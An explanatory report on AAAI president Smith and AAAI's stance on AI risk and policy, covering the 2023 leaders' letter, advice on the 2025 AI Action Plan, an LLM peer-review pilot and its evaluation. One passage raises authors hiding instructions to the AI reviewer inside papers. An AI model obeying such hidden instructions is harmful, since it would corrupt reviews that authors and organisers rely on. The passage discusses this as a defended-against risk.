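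The question was only about what scaling current approaches could achieve, so the 76% did not predict a plateau. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect new methods to produce AGI within a few years. Testing that answer would require knowing how much of the progress came from scaling.

Test scores alone cannot show how much of a model's improvement comes from more computing power and how much from better methods. Suppose a developer trains a new model with four times the computing power of the last one, and uses methods that need only a third as much computing for the same result. The new model will perform as if the developer had used 12 times the computing power with the old methods. In its explainer, METR attributes the progress of recent years to both scaling and better algorithms.

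The timing of the acceleration suggests that better methods have been important. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let them use more computing power on each question. This approach combines a change of method with extra computing power, so it does not cleanly separate the two causes either.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as a "current approach". Reasoning models already existed when they answered, so one person might regard today's systems as scaled-up versions of what they knew, and another as the new approach they thought was necessary. Experts still disagree about scaling. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel behind Stanford University's AI100 study concluded in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits.

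This progress will not necessarily lead to AGI. METR's explainer defines AGI as AI that can do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that take months. Faster progress in programming and mathematics, which Epoch AI's measures mainly cover, would not be enough to meet that definition. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because these are less suited to reinforcement learning. A model with higher test scores may also still be unable to keep learning on the job, one of the gaps the panel identified. But the 2025 survey is weak evidence that AGI is far away, because respondents to this question judged one route to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. METR also notes that AI systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research, which could bring AGI sooner.

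## What Smith and AAAI have said and done on AI risk and policy

Smith has made few public statements about the risks of AI or what governments should do about them. He signed a letter with 18 other AAAI leaders in 2023, and as president he has commented in an AAAI press release and an interview. AAAI has been more active. It advised the US government on AI policy in 2025, and later that year it used an LLM to review nearly 23,000 papers submitted to its conference.

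### The 2023 letter

In April 2023, 19 past, present and future presidents of AAAI published an open letter on managing progress in AI. Smith, then president-elect, was the only one who had not yet held the office. AAAI hosts the letter on its website, with a note that the views are those of the signatories.

The letter describes benefits of AI in areas such as medicine and weather forecasting, then names five concerns. AI systems can make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, give bad actors new tools, and affect jobs. It mentions "longer-term effects" without describing any, and does not discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI. Its requests fall to three groups:

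- **Governments** should fund research on large models and on AI's effects on society, encourage good practice in assessing risks, "insightfully regulate applications", and stop criminal uses.
- **Companies** should give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise. They should also be open about the technology they develop and share information about their safety and fairness work.
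- **Researchers**, including AAAI and its members, should do more on safety, ethics and social effects, and make room for these subjects at their main conferences.

The phrase about regulating applications suggests rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, rather than for training models. The letter proposes no specific law or agency. In line with the last request, AAAI included special tracks on social impact and on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at its 2026 conference.

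### The letter and the call for a pause

About two weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published a very different letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both later worked on AAAI's 2025 report.

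Both letters support safety research and some regulation, so they have more in common than their reputations suggest. They differ on whether development should wait for either.

The main argument for a pause is that competing companies can only stop together, because each has a reason to continue as long as its rivals do. Safety research also takes time, and extra funding may not help if new models arrive faster than researchers can learn to test them. The pause letter warned of losing control of civilization, a mistake nobody could correct afterward.

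AAAI's leaders proposed steps that did not require every lab to agree. A pause would have been hard to verify, and any developer that ignored it would have gained an advantage. It would also have delayed useful applications and done little about bias or privacy problems in systems already in use.

Neither letter dealt well with its main difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause, but no leading developer paused. The AAAI leaders' letter set no level of danger at which anyone should stop, and it relied on companies to volunteer access and information. Some of its requests would also have benefited the signatories' own profession, though that does not make them wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has since publicized a call to prohibit superintelligence, which goes well beyond that pause.

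Smith endorsed the AAAI leaders' text by signing it, but the text never mentions a pause, so his signature does not show that he opposed one.

### AAAI's advice on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, President Trump overturned a 2023 order by President Biden that had expanded safety requirements and reporting duties for AI developers (AIhub, *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect*, 2026). The White House then invited public comments until 15 March on what a new AI Action Plan should contain.

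AAAI's response has no date or signature. AAAI wrote that Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award "just this past week", and that news came on 5 March, so AAAI probably finished the document in mid-March. Smith may have become president a few days before. His name does not appear in the response, and there is no public evidence that he wrote it.

Its central argument is that public money paid for the research behind today's AI industry long before companies could profit from it. For example, the US defense research agency DARPA supported work on neural networks in the 1980s that performed poorly until computers improved. It also ran the driving competitions of 2004 to 2007 that helped start the self-driving car industry. AAAI concludes that the government should fund many approaches to AI, including unpopular ones, because it is hard to predict which will matter.

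The argument is sensible, but all its examples are successes, and AAAI does not say how many funded projects produced nothing useful. The response also calls reinforcement learning the "central learning mechanism" for building LLMs, but developers first train these models to predict text and use reinforcement learning afterward.

The table compares the government's plan, published on 23 July 2025, with AAAI's main requests. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers shared access to computing power, data and models, and NIST is the US standards agency.

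| AAAI's request | The July 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Increase federal spending on AI research every year | Supported basic AI research but gave no amounts |
| Support NAIRR and publicize its benefits | Supported NAIRR and wanted to put it on a lasting footing |
| Create a national award for advances in AI | No such award |
| Fund fellowships for graduate students | No such program |
| Give NIST's AI Safety Institute more money and 10% more staff each year | Gave the institute, by then renamed, a large role in testing AI, but set no staffing target |
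| Encourage open releases of AI advances and data | Encouraged open-source and open-weight models |
| Hold regular international meetings of experts | Concentrated on exporting US technology to allies and countering China |

The plan matched AAAI's requests most closely on NAIRR and open releases, and least closely on funding for people. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would also have cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, by more than half, while keeping its funding for AI research about the same. The government received more than 10,000 responses, many with similar requests, so the overlap is not evidence that AAAI changed the plan.

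The response differs in tone from the 2023 letter. It supports testing and safety standards, but mainly as a way to make innovation faster and more secure, and says requirements should not be "unnecessarily burdensome". It leaves out the letter's concerns about bias, privacy and jobs. This may reflect the audience more than a change of mind, because the administration had just made removing barriers to AI its official policy.

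### How the AI review pilot worked

AAAI can only advise governments, but it decides how people use AI at its own conference. Submissions roughly doubled for the 2026 meeting, and the society needed nearly three times as many people to review them. On 16 May 2025 AAAI announced that it would try using LLMs in peer review. An LLM would write one extra review of each paper in the first round and later summarize the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members.

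According to the press release, the LLM would not replace any reviewer, score papers, or decide which to accept, and human experts would review everything it produced. Smith called the pilot "a careful, measured approach to incorporating new technology into the scientific review process". He said that AAAI was exploring how LLMs could complement "the irreplaceable expertise and judgment of our human reviewers", and that scientific integrity and data privacy were "non-negotiable priorities".

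The pilot's developers describe the system and its results in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Each paper went through these steps:

1. The system converted the paper into structured text, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, in five separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
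3. It drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper, and revised it.
4. A second model looked for problems in the finished review, such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities. The developers read the reviews it flagged.
5. Human reviewers could see the AI review after they had submitted their own, which kept it from influencing their first opinion. Authors whose papers reached the second round could reply to it.

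The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. It cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total, and OpenAI donated the credits.

The promise that people would review everything depended heavily on the senior committee members. The developers read early output from part of the first batch and the reviews that the second model flagged. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* made the senior members responsible for removing harmful content from the rest. There were about 2,000 senior members, so each would have had to check 11 or 12 AI reviews on average, on top of their usual work.

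### What authors and reviewers thought

Biswas and colleagues attached a questionnaire to every review, whether written by a person or the AI. Authors and committee members rated statements such as "This review accurately identified technical errors" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participation was anonymous and unpaid, and did not affect decisions about papers, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026*.

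The researchers received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. The AI reviews had better average ratings on six of nine criteria and worse ones on three. These are the differences the paper highlights:

| Criterion | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
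| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasizing minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper, so the reviews probably had a modest effect on which papers AAAI accepted, though they could have mattered for borderline papers.

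The overall differences are less reliable than they look because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Committee members gave 71% of the ratings of AI reviews but only 35% of the ratings of human ones. If every author rated every review 0 and every committee member rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members, so the mix of raters is unlikely to explain the whole result. It could still have made the overall differences larger or smaller.

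Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The survey responses about AI reviews covered less than 9% of the papers, even if each response concerned a different paper.

In a separate test, the researchers used an LLM to insert 783 errors into published papers, then counted how many the system found. It caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The five-stage design helps, but the system still missed more than a third of the errors. The test did not include human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the AI is better at finding errors than people are.

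The people who ran the evaluation also had a stake in the result. Biswas's team built the system it was assessing. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board, proposed the pilot and arranged OpenAI's sponsorship, as Robinson-Johnson reported in *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI* (2025). Both Kolter and Biswas are on AAAI's Executive Council. The researchers published unfavorable results, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

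### Objections to AI reviews

In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others said that the reviews were too long and dwelt on small problems. Biswas and colleagues reply that shorter limits would easily fix the length, and that people and AI have complementary strengths. Shorter reviews might still not pick out the most serious problem, and the researchers acknowledge that this remains unsolved.

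Another objection is that authors could manipulate the system, for example by hiding instructions to the AI in a paper. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in peer review* cites research suggesting that generative AI could make every stage of review vulnerable to manipulation. AAAI says it tested the system against known attacks and had safeguards to detect them. The developers have kept the exact prompts secret to make attacks harder. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the safeguards.

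Some respondents objected in principle because they thought that AI undermines the trust and human effort on which peer review depends, or that reviewers would lose their skills and authors would start tailoring their papers to the AI. Keeping people in charge of decisions only partly answers these objections, because a reviewer who expects the AI to check the mathematics may stop checking it. But AI is already adding to the number of papers that people must review. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 journal article, describes a project that produced more than 400 AI-generated economics papers in two months.

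AAAI gave every paper in full review an AI review, whether or not its authors wanted one. Other conferences have tried more limited approaches. ICML, a large machine learning conference, offered authors AI feedback before the 2026 deadline and kept it out of the review process. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, which Biswas also leads, includes only reviewers and authors who consent.

### Smith's public remarks in 2026

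On 23 January 2026, at the Singapore conference, Smith moderated an hour-long panel on the future of AI with former AAAI presidents Raj Reddy, Eric Horvitz, Manuela Veloso and Bart Selman. In its description of the panel, AAAI (2025) mentioned "expectations and hype" about AGI, concern about harmful consequences, and how to ensure responsible use. The topics included technical challenges, the prospects for AGI, and "potential AI risks and solutions". The description is unsigned, and choosing a topic for a panel does not imply a position on it.

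AAAI (2026) lists the session as the "Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research" and links to a recording on the video site Underline, which anyone with a free account can watch. The panel is easy to confuse with the 2025 report because their titles are nearly the same.

Smith gave his own opinions in an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency, published on 28 January. *AI needs lifelong learning, says senior expert*, by Shu, Zhao and colleagues, quotes him as saying, "I just think AGI is not around the corner." His main reason was that people learn throughout their lives, while developers train an LLM and then freeze it. Developers can adjust its behavior afterward, but he said this does not extend its knowledge in new directions and can disrupt what it already does well.

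He also said that LLMs capture correlations rather than causes, and that systems that appear to plan are following steps programmed in advance. This describes the LLMs of a few years ago better than current reasoning models, which can work out and revise their own steps. His point about continual learning has held up better. But Smith also said LLMs had solved problems that seemed to need a graduate student's intelligence, and he described a project in his lab in which self-driving cars use LLMs to share what they detect and warn each other about hidden pedestrians.

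Smith said AI-generated misinformation and altered reality were more immediate concerns for him than AGI. "We need appropriate guardrails," he told Xinhua. The article does not report whether he meant laws, technical safeguards or companies' own rules. AAAI's blog (2026) does not clarify this, since the three posts it listed in early December 2026 were all about running the January conference.
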